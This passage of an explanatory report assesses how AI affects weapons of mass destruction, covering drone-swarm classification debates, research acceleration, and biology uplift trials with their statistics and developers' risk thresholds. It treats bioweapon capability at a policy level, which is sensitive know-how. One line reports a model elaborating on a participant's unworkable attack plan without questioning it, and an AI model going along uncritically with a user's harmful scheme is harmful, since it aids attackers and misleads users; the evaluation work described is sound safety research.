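This result is much weaker evidence that anyone is closer to having a new chemical weapon. The program's rediscovery of known agents suggests that it had learned something real about toxicity, but doesn't show how many of the new molecules would be as poisonous as predicted, or whether a chemist could make them. A shortage of poisons hasn't held attackers back either, since chemists have known of lethal agents for more than a century. A novel agent would be most useful to a government that could already manufacture the known ones.

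Much of the coverage left out these limits. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), an article in the Canadian disarmament magazine *The Ploughshares Monitor*, described the output as 40,000 "new possible biochemical weapons", although some weren't new and all were predictions. It did note that existing arms control would limit or prevent their development. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals based on the purpose people make them for, so the ban also covers newly invented nerve agents.

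### Why materials matter more for some weapons

AI researchers worry much less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones, because the main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. Physicists worked out the principles in the 1940s, but most states and all terrorist groups lack enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large, expensive plants, which international inspectors watch for. AI might save a government's engineers some time, but the government would still need the plants.

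Radiological weapons are limited by materials for a different reason. Their design is so simple that expert advice adds little, and the hard part is getting a strong radioactive source. They would also probably kill far fewer people. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of unmanned weapons, leaves them out of his list of weapons that can easily cause mass casualties, in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study published by a US Air Force research centre.

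Knowledge matters more with chemical weapons, but so does quantity, because a poison doesn't reproduce. Kallenborn reports that gas caused more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths in the First World War. Industrial states needed several years of production to do that much harm.

Biological agents reproduce, so the damage from a contagious one needn't depend on how much was made. Knowledge and skill make up more of the barrier to making one, and AI can therefore affect more of it. Materials still matter. Sandbrink regarded access to synthetic DNA as the critical step between a design on a computer and a physical agent, and wanted governments to require suppliers to screen their orders. But this kind of commercial checkpoint is easier to overlook than a uranium plant.

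AI could make nuclear war more likely even without helping anyone build a bomb. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) mentions that better data processing could reveal previously secure launch sites. A government that no longer trusted its ability to retaliate might be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis.

### The case that drone swarms qualify

AI is itself part of the weapon in an armed drone that chooses its own targets. The Pentagon defines a weapons system as fully autonomous if it is able and authorised to select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Just Security's summary. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones recognise and kill people. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind it, said he wanted to show how autonomous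 weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

To test that statement, Kallenborn defined a swarm as several unmanned craft that pursue a shared goal and adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. A large number of drones that people coordinate or program in advance is only "drones en masse".

He then had to decide what a weapon of mass destruction is, and he found the existing definitions little help. One survey had counted 20 in use by the US government alone. Those that list types of weapon give no reason for adding a new one, while those based on damage alone would include the airliners of 11 September 2001. He also found the UN's test of "comparable" effect too loose, since assassins have used a biological toxin to kill a single person, and a handgun can do the same. Kallenborn asked instead why governments treat these weapons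 separately, and came up with three reasons:

- **Degree of harm.** The weapons can easily kill very large numbers of people. He thought swarms would pass, because a big enough swarm could exceed any threshold one cared to set.
- **Morality.** The weapons can't reliably spare civilians. Swarms under human control would fail this test, he argued, but armed and fully autonomous ones would pass it, because their software couldn't yet tell soldiers from civilians.
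- **Method of action.** The weapons harm people through disease, poison or radiation. Swarms fail, since they carry ordinary arms.

Kallenborn concluded that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction and that other drone swarms are not. Classifying the armed, fully autonomous swarms this way would bring them under the Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which restrict where states may place weapons of mass destruction but do not define the term. In War on the Rocks, Kallenborn conceded that the term has clear flaws, which the Iraq war exposed, but thought it still mattered because of these legal consequences.

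Other writers have accepted Kallenborn's conclusion or reached a similar one. Whittlestone and Clarke cite him and call it a "strong case", but add no new evidence. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, makes a legal argument from the UN's wording about future weapons.

Any weapon could kill on a vast scale if an army had enough of it, as rifles have. The usual argument for treating autonomous weapons differently is that they are scalable, which the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) explains as the ability to increase a system's impact "just by having lots more of it". A million rifles need a million soldiers, and a million remotely piloted drones would need a great many pilots. Russell argues that autonomous weapons remove this limit, so one person could in principle launch a million of them. In Issues in Science and Technology's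 *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he calls them "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

Russell and Kallenborn both call swarms weapons of mass destruction, but for nearly opposite reasons. Kallenborn's moral test depends on swarms being unable to tell people apart. Russell fears that they will do it well, and could kill all the men of a certain age in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. He came to think that the campaign had made a strategic mistake by emphasizing accidental targeting. As recognition software improves, Kallenborn's reason gets weaker and Russell's gets stronger.

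Kallenborn discusses the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that robots might one day spare civilians better than soldiers do, partly because robots are expendable and can risk holding their fire. Kallenborn replied that robots were not close to having the necessary judgement, and quoted a 2012 prediction that even a limited ability to tell combatants from civilians, in narrow circumstances, might take up to 50 years. That timetable now looks far too slow for recognising objects and faces. Judging whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or a wounded soldier who has given up is harder, because the answer depends on context.

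### Parts from civilian research

Autonomous weapons depend on perception and navigation, which civilian researchers have developed for their own purposes, and conversation has almost no role in them. When Russell assessed the technology for a UN meeting in 2015, the software in self-driving cars could already track people and vehicles, and robots could explore and map the inside of a building. Arms control groups were then saying that autonomous weapons might be 20 to 30 years away, but his colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops". He adds that a weapon is in one way easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, while an army might be satisfied with a weapon that works 80% of the time.

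By 2024, manufacturers in 16 countries offered at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds something to attack. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures and states that some models can identify individual people by their faces. The paper traces ground robots' ability to navigate and detect targets to methods from autonomous driving and computer vision.

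Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't think restricting AI research would stop these weapons from spreading, because the engineers are not scarce and much of the software is free for anyone to use. Export controls on advanced chips would also do little, since a drone has to run on a small, low-power chip. The chip they examined was below the American export threshold by a factor of 48. They think controlling military data and finished targeting models is more practical, because a system trained on city traffic has not learned what a battlefield looks like.

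The Ploughshares Monitor's article was more reassuring. It argued that sophisticated AI weapons remain difficult to develop, partly because advanced chips are hard to get, and that civilian software may behave unpredictably in combat. The difficulty of getting chips matters for the largest AI models but hardly for drones. Unpredictability is the better argument, though it would discourage a careful army more than a terrorist.

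### Objections to the swarm argument

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the film's scenario "very much science fiction" in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters (2018) lists the four assumptions he rejected: that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that terrorists would obtain the drones, and that terrorists would be capable of large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". After the film's defenders replied, he wrote in CNAS (2018) that both sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions would react.

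Later events have supported each side on some points. Autonomous attack drones are now ordinary military products, and Israel became the first state to use a swarm in combat in May 2021, according to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*. But defences work quite often. Choussat (2026), who believes that states are gradually creating a new class of weapon of mass destruction, acknowledges that about 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. But he argues that drones have still been decisive in Ukraine, and that jamming has pushed their makers towards more autonomy.

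If three-quarters of a swarm fails, the attacker needs four times as many drones to do the same damage. Such losses make an attack more expensive but don't limit how large it can be. A small group would be less likely to succeed, because it would have to buy or build the extra drones without anyone noticing. Kallenborn himself says in his later chapter that swarms need a strong industrial base and are vulnerable to interference with their communications. This makes the danger from governments more plausible than the danger from terrorists that the film emphasised.

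The evidence for scaling is also limited. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, Kallenborn cites Intel's drone displays, which grew from 100 craft in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. But drones in a light show follow a planned routine in an empty sky, with nobody trying to shoot them down, and by Kallenborn's own definition such drones are not a swarm. He also lists ways in which swarms fall short of nuclear weapons, including that they would be a less reliable deterrent because so many defences are possible. He suggests that if swarms became common, states might hang up nets to stop them.

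Limiting swarms may matter more than deciding whether they count as weapons of mass destruction. Russell's group of advocates and opponents discussed a compromise modelled on an 1868 declaration against small exploding bullets. The compromise would ban small anti-personnel weapons but allow autonomous tanks, submarines and aircraft. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate any treaty on autonomous weapons because the United States and Russia were opposed.

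### Weapons from a century of research in a decade

Drone swarms and engineered diseases are easy to imagine, but AI could also lead to weapons that nobody can foresee yet. Nobody could have drawn up a sensible policy on nuclear weapons in 1925, because physicists had not yet discovered fission. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could soon bring several surprises as big as that discovery within the space of a few years.

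They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, while the human research workforce grows by about 4%. AI's contribution is small at first, but once it matches the human one, total research effort should grow at something closer to the AI rate. They allow for diminishing returns, since discoveries get harder to make and researchers duplicate one another's work. On their model, fitting a century of progress into ten years takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. In their conservative case, AI effort grows fivefold a year after reaching parity with humans:

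$$5^{10}\approx 10^{7}$$

This is more than 10,000 times the increase they need. They think parity is fairly likely within two decades, and that a century's worth of progress in a decade would then be more likely than not.

Some of the dangers they list are familiar, including new biological weapons, drone swarms and much larger nuclear arsenals. They also discuss atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building objects molecule by molecule, which could produce medicines as well as weapons. Faster research would itself be a danger. If events had moved ten times faster, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Diplomats took years to negotiate the treaties that followed, and faster research wouldn't speed up such negotiations.

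Research needs experiments, equipment and materials as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They argue that AI could plan experiments far more carefully, simulate some of them and eventually run laboratories with robots. They also point out that average progress could be very fast even if some fields barely advanced, because mathematics, computer science and computational biology depend less on physical work.

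That last argument works less well for weapons than for progress in general. A century of progress in mathematics would not by itself produce a new explosive. AI results in mathematics fit the prediction that such fields would speed up first, so they are weak evidence about fields that depend on slow or costly experiments. Physicists understood the basic idea of the atomic bomb within months of discovering fission, but the United States then spent years and a great deal of money producing the material. Montague's objection that intelligence can't replace missing data about the world also applies. Physical bottlenecks would therefore probably delay new weapons by more than the paper's average suggests, unless robots removed them.

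Faster research could also improve defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest ultraviolet lighting that disinfects indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new diseases early. None of these requires knowing in advance which disease is coming, which is a large advantage against an unforeseen threat. But a government has to have them in place before an attack, and the attacker chooses the timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think drones currently favour the attacker, because a swarm costs much less than protection against it.

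Some defences could make war more likely. If one nuclear power were about to complete an effective missile shield, its rivals would expect to lose their ability to retaliate and might feel pressure to strike while they still could. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years if research accelerates as they predict, though they don't give a figure for the increase.

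## What have experiments with people found?

Uplift trials test the barrier-lowering argument directly by giving an AI model to some people but not others and comparing how the two groups perform. In the trials so far, models have greatly improved what beginners can do at a computer. But in the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, access to a model did not measurably increase the number of beginners who finished the work.

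### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices but sometimes biologists with doctorates. They usually assign participants to groups at random, because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from people who don't. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can use the internet and one or more AI models. Developers often supply a version of their model without safeguards, so that the trial measures what the model can do rather than how often it refuses.

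Participants always know which group they are in, because a chatbot has no placebo equivalent, and this may affect how hard they try. Careful trials don't tell the people marking the results which group each participant was in.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial relies on a proxy, a safer task that shares some of the difficulty. The proxy may be a set of hard biology questions, a written plan or laboratory work with harmless materials. Questions are quick to mark, but someone who can answer them may be unable to use the answers. A written plan shows whether a person can put the answers together, but not whether the plan would work. Laboratory work does show that, but it takes months, and the organisers still provide the equipment and supplies an attacker would have to obtain. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic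 calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

Plans are also hard to score, because a single fatal mistake ruins a plan however good the rest is. A plan that would certainly fail can therefore get a high average mark. For this reason, some trials count critical failures, which are errors that would each ruin the whole plan. Even on this measure, a drop from ten critical failures to five counts as an improvement, although the plan still wouldn't work.

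### The early planning trials

The first trials with control groups found little evidence that chatbots helped. In a study for RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, plan a hypothetical biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. The quality of their plans did not differ significantly. The chatbots were public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the study may have understated what they could do.

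OpenAI ran a larger trial the same year, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the experts who had GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those who did not, and the students 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the experts gained 0.82 points and the students 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. The experts gained more than the students, whereas one would expect the opposite if chatbots mostly help beginners, but that difference could also be due to chance.

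Both trials used models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic later ran similar trials, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts marked the plans. Plans by people who had Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures than plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic presented this as an update to the earlier null result.

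Each group in that trial had only eight to ten members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), so one unusually able participant could have noticeably changed a group's average. The institute's July 2025 survey of seven leading developers listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic, so most of the evidence from planning trials with recent models comes from one company.

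### Novices with models at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI models and without them. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They typically did one long coding task each, either with models or without, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with AI could use several leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and compare their answers.

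The main result is that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate" than the controls, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, and it exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of scores. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The controls were right about 5% of the time, so the calculation goes:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 4.16\approx 0.22,\qquad \frac{0.22}{1+0.22}\approx 18\%$$

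Allowing for rounding, that matches the accuracy of just over 17% that Zhang and colleagues report. Novices with models therefore got roughly three and a half times as many answers right, which is still a large effect, but they got more than four in five wrong.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with AI models and 5% without, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, which favored the novices. Still, the results show that people could give expert-level answers without specialist training.

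The models usually did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, experts scored 33% and novices using models scored 25%. Many novices must have changed or ignored a model's correct answer, or failed to ask for one.

The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful for open-ended problems. Leaked questions may also explain the result. A few participants found the test's questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

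In one long virology task, the group with AI did no better than the controls, scoring 53% against 58%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, so the model could not help them find it. This suggests that finding the right source is one of the tasks where a model helps most. The evidence is weak because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

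The trial is limited evidence about ordinary people because only ten participants provided the written answers, and some participants had previously worked on testing language models. Such people probably know better than most how to get a useful reply.

### Biologists with stronger models

Anthropic has since run trials with people who already know some biology, and it describes two of them in the 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview.

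In the first experiment, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure that had already been published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures. The 12 participants who had Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten who had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

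The groups were small, so the differences between models are not very reliable. In a previous trial, participants with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group with its successor. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and Anthropic warns that such differences in conditions may have affected the results.

Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. That may seem a long way from 4.3, but the number of usable protocols could rise much faster than the average improves. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the 18 failures occurs independently and with equal probability. The chance that a protocol has none of them is then:

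$$\left(1-\frac{4.3}{18}\right)^{18}\approx 0.7\%,\qquad \left(1-\frac{1.8}{18}\right)^{18}\approx 15\%$$

Reducing the average from 4.3 to 1.8 would therefore make flawless protocols about 20 times as common. The exact figures mean little, because real mistakes are not independent: a careful person avoids many at once. But researchers can still find no complete protocols for several generations of models and then a fair number with the next. Even a flawless protocol would still have to be carried out, which Anthropic stresses is difficult for experts too.

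In the second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic lists no control group for this trial, so the result reflects the quality of the plans but can't show how much the model contributed to them.

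Later system cards describe exercises in which teams designed a defence against a crop disease or did similar work in plant pathology. In June 2026, with Claude Mythos 5, teams of biologists from other fields did better overall than teams with plant pathologists. Anthropic reports that graders estimated two people had done 40 to 95 days' work in two days. In September, with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams were marginally ahead, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart by their work. There were only five teams, two with specialists and three without, so the change in order is probably due to chance.

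These exercises suggest that a biologist with a good model can work competently in a neighbouring field. Because every team had a model, the exercises measure how much specialist knowledge still mattered, but not how much the model added. According to Anthropic, seven of the nine participants who gave a view in September thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but people often misjudge what they could have done otherwise. Each biologist also worked with an expert in using language models, and few lone attackers would have that help.

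### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The first laboratory trials were far too small to detect a moderate effect. In 2024 Anthropic asked eight people to carry out some basic laboratory procedures and saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, so there was little room for improvement. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a similar pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab.

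A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. One of its organisers explained why it was necessary in reflections published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work (METR, 2026).

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston for the nonprofit Active Site. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to the internet group and 77 to the AI group, which had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training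 in using language models before learning their group.

The participants then worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They had five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the materials were harmless and the tasks did not combine into a real project. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to request. They could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

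Hong and colleagues' main measure, specified before the trial began, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did so. The table gives the results for each task, with counts calculated from the ratios and differences in the paper.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
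|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (preparatory) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA (follow-up) | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

The figure in the last row is the risk ratio, which divides one group's success rate by the other's:

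$$\text{RR}=\frac{4/77}{5/76}\approx 0.79$$

Taken at face value, the AI group was 21% less likely to finish. But the numbers are so small that two more finishers in that group would have raised the ratio to 1.18 and turned the apparent harm into an apparent benefit. A standard approximation shows how uncertain the ratio is. It works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error depends on the number of successes and the size of each group:

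$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{77}+\frac{1}{5}-\frac{1}{76}}\approx 0.65$$

$$0.79\times e^{\pm 1.96\times 0.65}\approx 0.22\ \text{to}\ 2.8$$

Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, whose denominators are the numbers of people who succeeded. Adding hundreds of participants who all failed would hardly have narrowed the interval.

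Forecasters had expected a different result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a companion survey to the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues cite its forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The trial's interval for the ratio between the groups doesn't exclude the forecast ratio of 2.25. Its interval for the difference does exclude the forecast gap of 15 percentage points, since it runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the AI group. The trial thus rules out models of that period turning a large share of novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled a small chance of success.

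### Why the pooled estimate is higher

A second figure from the same trial, a 1.42-fold improvement, seems to contradict the 0.79. Hong and colleagues calculated it after seeing the results, using a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in ability between participants. It estimates how much AI would help with one "typical" task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. This interval and the earlier one measure different things and have the same upper limit by coincidence.

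The two figures differ mostly because they use different amounts of the data. The 0.79 is based on nine people. The pooled estimate also uses everyone who succeeded at only some tasks, and the AI group was ahead on four of the five tasks. The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. So even for the same outcome, the pooled analysis shows a probable modest benefit instead of a slight disadvantage. It deserves somewhat less trust than a measure chosen in advance, because researchers who see the data first can choose among many analyses. However, Hong and colleagues tried several versions and got similar results.

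Participants who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at others. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. If these successes had been unrelated, fewer than two people would be expected to manage both, yet at least five did. In the risk-chain model of Sandberg and Nelson, a benefit on each task multiplies across the sequence, so a 1.42-fold gain on three independent tasks would come to almost threefold. Because a few able participants did well at everything, improving the odds on each task added fewer finishers than this multiplication would suggest. The same pattern means that a long chain of steps screens out fewer novices than one would calculate from average success rates.

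The AI group also got further before failing. Its members were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably presents the result as some evidence against a large effect and signs of a modest one. An attacker with more than eight weeks might eventually turn a head start into a finished product, although some of the participants who got further may just have been stuck at a later stage.

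Righetti was a senior author of this trial. His estimates of bioterrorism risk assume that a future AI would make novices roughly ten times as likely to be capable of the technical work. The trial didn't show an effect that large, but it doesn't refute his assumption, which is about a stronger system.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

When a novice with a chatbot fails in the laboratory, either the novice couldn't carry out good advice or the advice was wrong. The first explanation fits the view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, and would mean that better models would help little. Better models could help a great deal if the advice was wrong.

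The DNA task is one way to tell these apart, because part of it required no laboratory skill. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which suggests that hands-on work was the main obstacle.

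Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that many of the 56 had asked for a mixture of right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not have worked, and another four had the right components but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable plan. The two ways of counting give very different success rates for the hands-on stage:

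$$\frac{12}{56}\approx 21\%,\qquad \frac{12}{29}\approx 41\%$$

About four in five people with a sound plan failed at the lab work by the first count, and about three in five by the second. Lab work remains a serious obstacle, but more than half of the people who requested materials never had a plan that could succeed, however skilled they were in the lab.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, since people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate "could be as high as" 41%. But some people may have reached the right plan too late to finish, which would make the figure too low. The recount also covers only the AI group, so it doesn't give a corrected estimate of uplift.

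Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. They expect newer models to provide more uplift. SecureBio had argued a week earlier that people overrate tacit knowledge, so it was inclined to reach this conclusion, but the counts come from the participants' own notebooks and support it reasonably well. The counts can't show how many novices would follow the better advice successfully.

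### Why users get less than the model can give

In these trials, a model's score when tested alone poorly predicted what people achieved with it. Lack of manual skill explains only part of this gap, because Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in work done entirely at a computer.

Part of the explanation is that the tests provide help that a novice in a laboratory doesn't get. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide which details are relevant and describe them. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants lacked the background to do this or to recognise a wrong answer. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what is happening.

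People who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells than people who used them little, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a real benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

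Novices are badly placed to judge whether a model is right, and so whether to trust it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants who had models and said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the controls. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and 83% of those with models tried to check the answers. This suggests that some of them rejected correct answers. In the laboratory, where the models often recommended the wrong components, more deference would have made the results worse.

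Experts have an advantage in using these models. Anthropic observed with Mythos 5.1 that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's scientists said they needed their expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Partly for such reasons, Anthropic gives less weight to high test scores and short exercises when it judges how dangerous a model is.

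The gap may not last, because models need less and less steering. In the Mythos Preview trial, the model working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. If a model can produce as good a plan without help, the user's skill at asking questions no longer limits planning much. The user would still have to do the laboratory work.

### What the trials have not measured

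The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a 90% chance would have required roughly 440 people in each group. An easier task would also increase the number of successes, but it would be a poorer proxy for the work that matters.

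Delay also limits what the trial can show about current models. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026 and the reanalysis in November. By then, several generations of models had replaced those in the trial. A laboratory trial this long will nearly always describe systems that most people have stopped using. Its results are best treated as a rough minimum for what current models can do, since improvement on computer-based tasks may not carry over fully to laboratory work.

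Laboratory trials have included few trained biologists. Novices are far more numerous, but trained people start much closer to success and are better at spotting bad advice, so they may be the first to gain a dangerous ability. Testing them would also have a statistical advantage, because more of them would finish. But it would be expensive, and a convincing result could itself be sensitive.

The laboratory trials also did not test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or avoiding notice. In the largest trial, each participant could work for at most 156 hours and could not ask anyone for advice or study at home. A determined attacker might have far more time, but would have to find the equipment that Active Site provided.

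Some evidence is never published. Meta says it ran an uplift trial with novices for its Llama 4 models, but gave no figures. Companies and researchers also withhold the plans that participants wrote and many of the questions they answered. They have good reasons, since a plan with its mistakes marked would be useful to someone planning an attack. But outsiders therefore can't check whether a "critical failure" would have stopped someone, or how easily that person could have fixed it.

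## How do developers judge whether a model is dangerous?

Laboratory trials are too slow to guide each release. Anthropic alone released three leading models in the ten weeks to 9 November 2026. Developers therefore rely on faster tests and experts' opinions. Most start by describing a threat, meaning who might use a model and what harm they might cause. They then set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protections. Finally, they test the model, compare the results with the threshold and decide which protections the model needs.

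At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risks (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The promises were voluntary, though some laws now require developers to publish their safety frameworks. According to Anthropic, every framework published by a leading developer by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. The company is concerned about how viruses spread, and about cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits, which have removed some of the material obstacles that used to protect people.

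### Thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the company's current thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. In practice, this means a well-funded team with the model could complete, from start to finish, work that otherwise requires one of a few world-leading specialists.

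The two thresholds roughly match Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and a higher ceiling of harm. CB-1 is about beginners, while CB-2 is about a team that already has money and staff but can't recruit the right expert.

OpenAI calls its equivalents High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention. Anthropic's CB-2 has no explicit criterion for full automation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for High and Critical.

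OpenAI's framework measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If the baseline were today's internet, including the models already on sale, small increases could add up to a very dangerous model without any single release looking like a large step.

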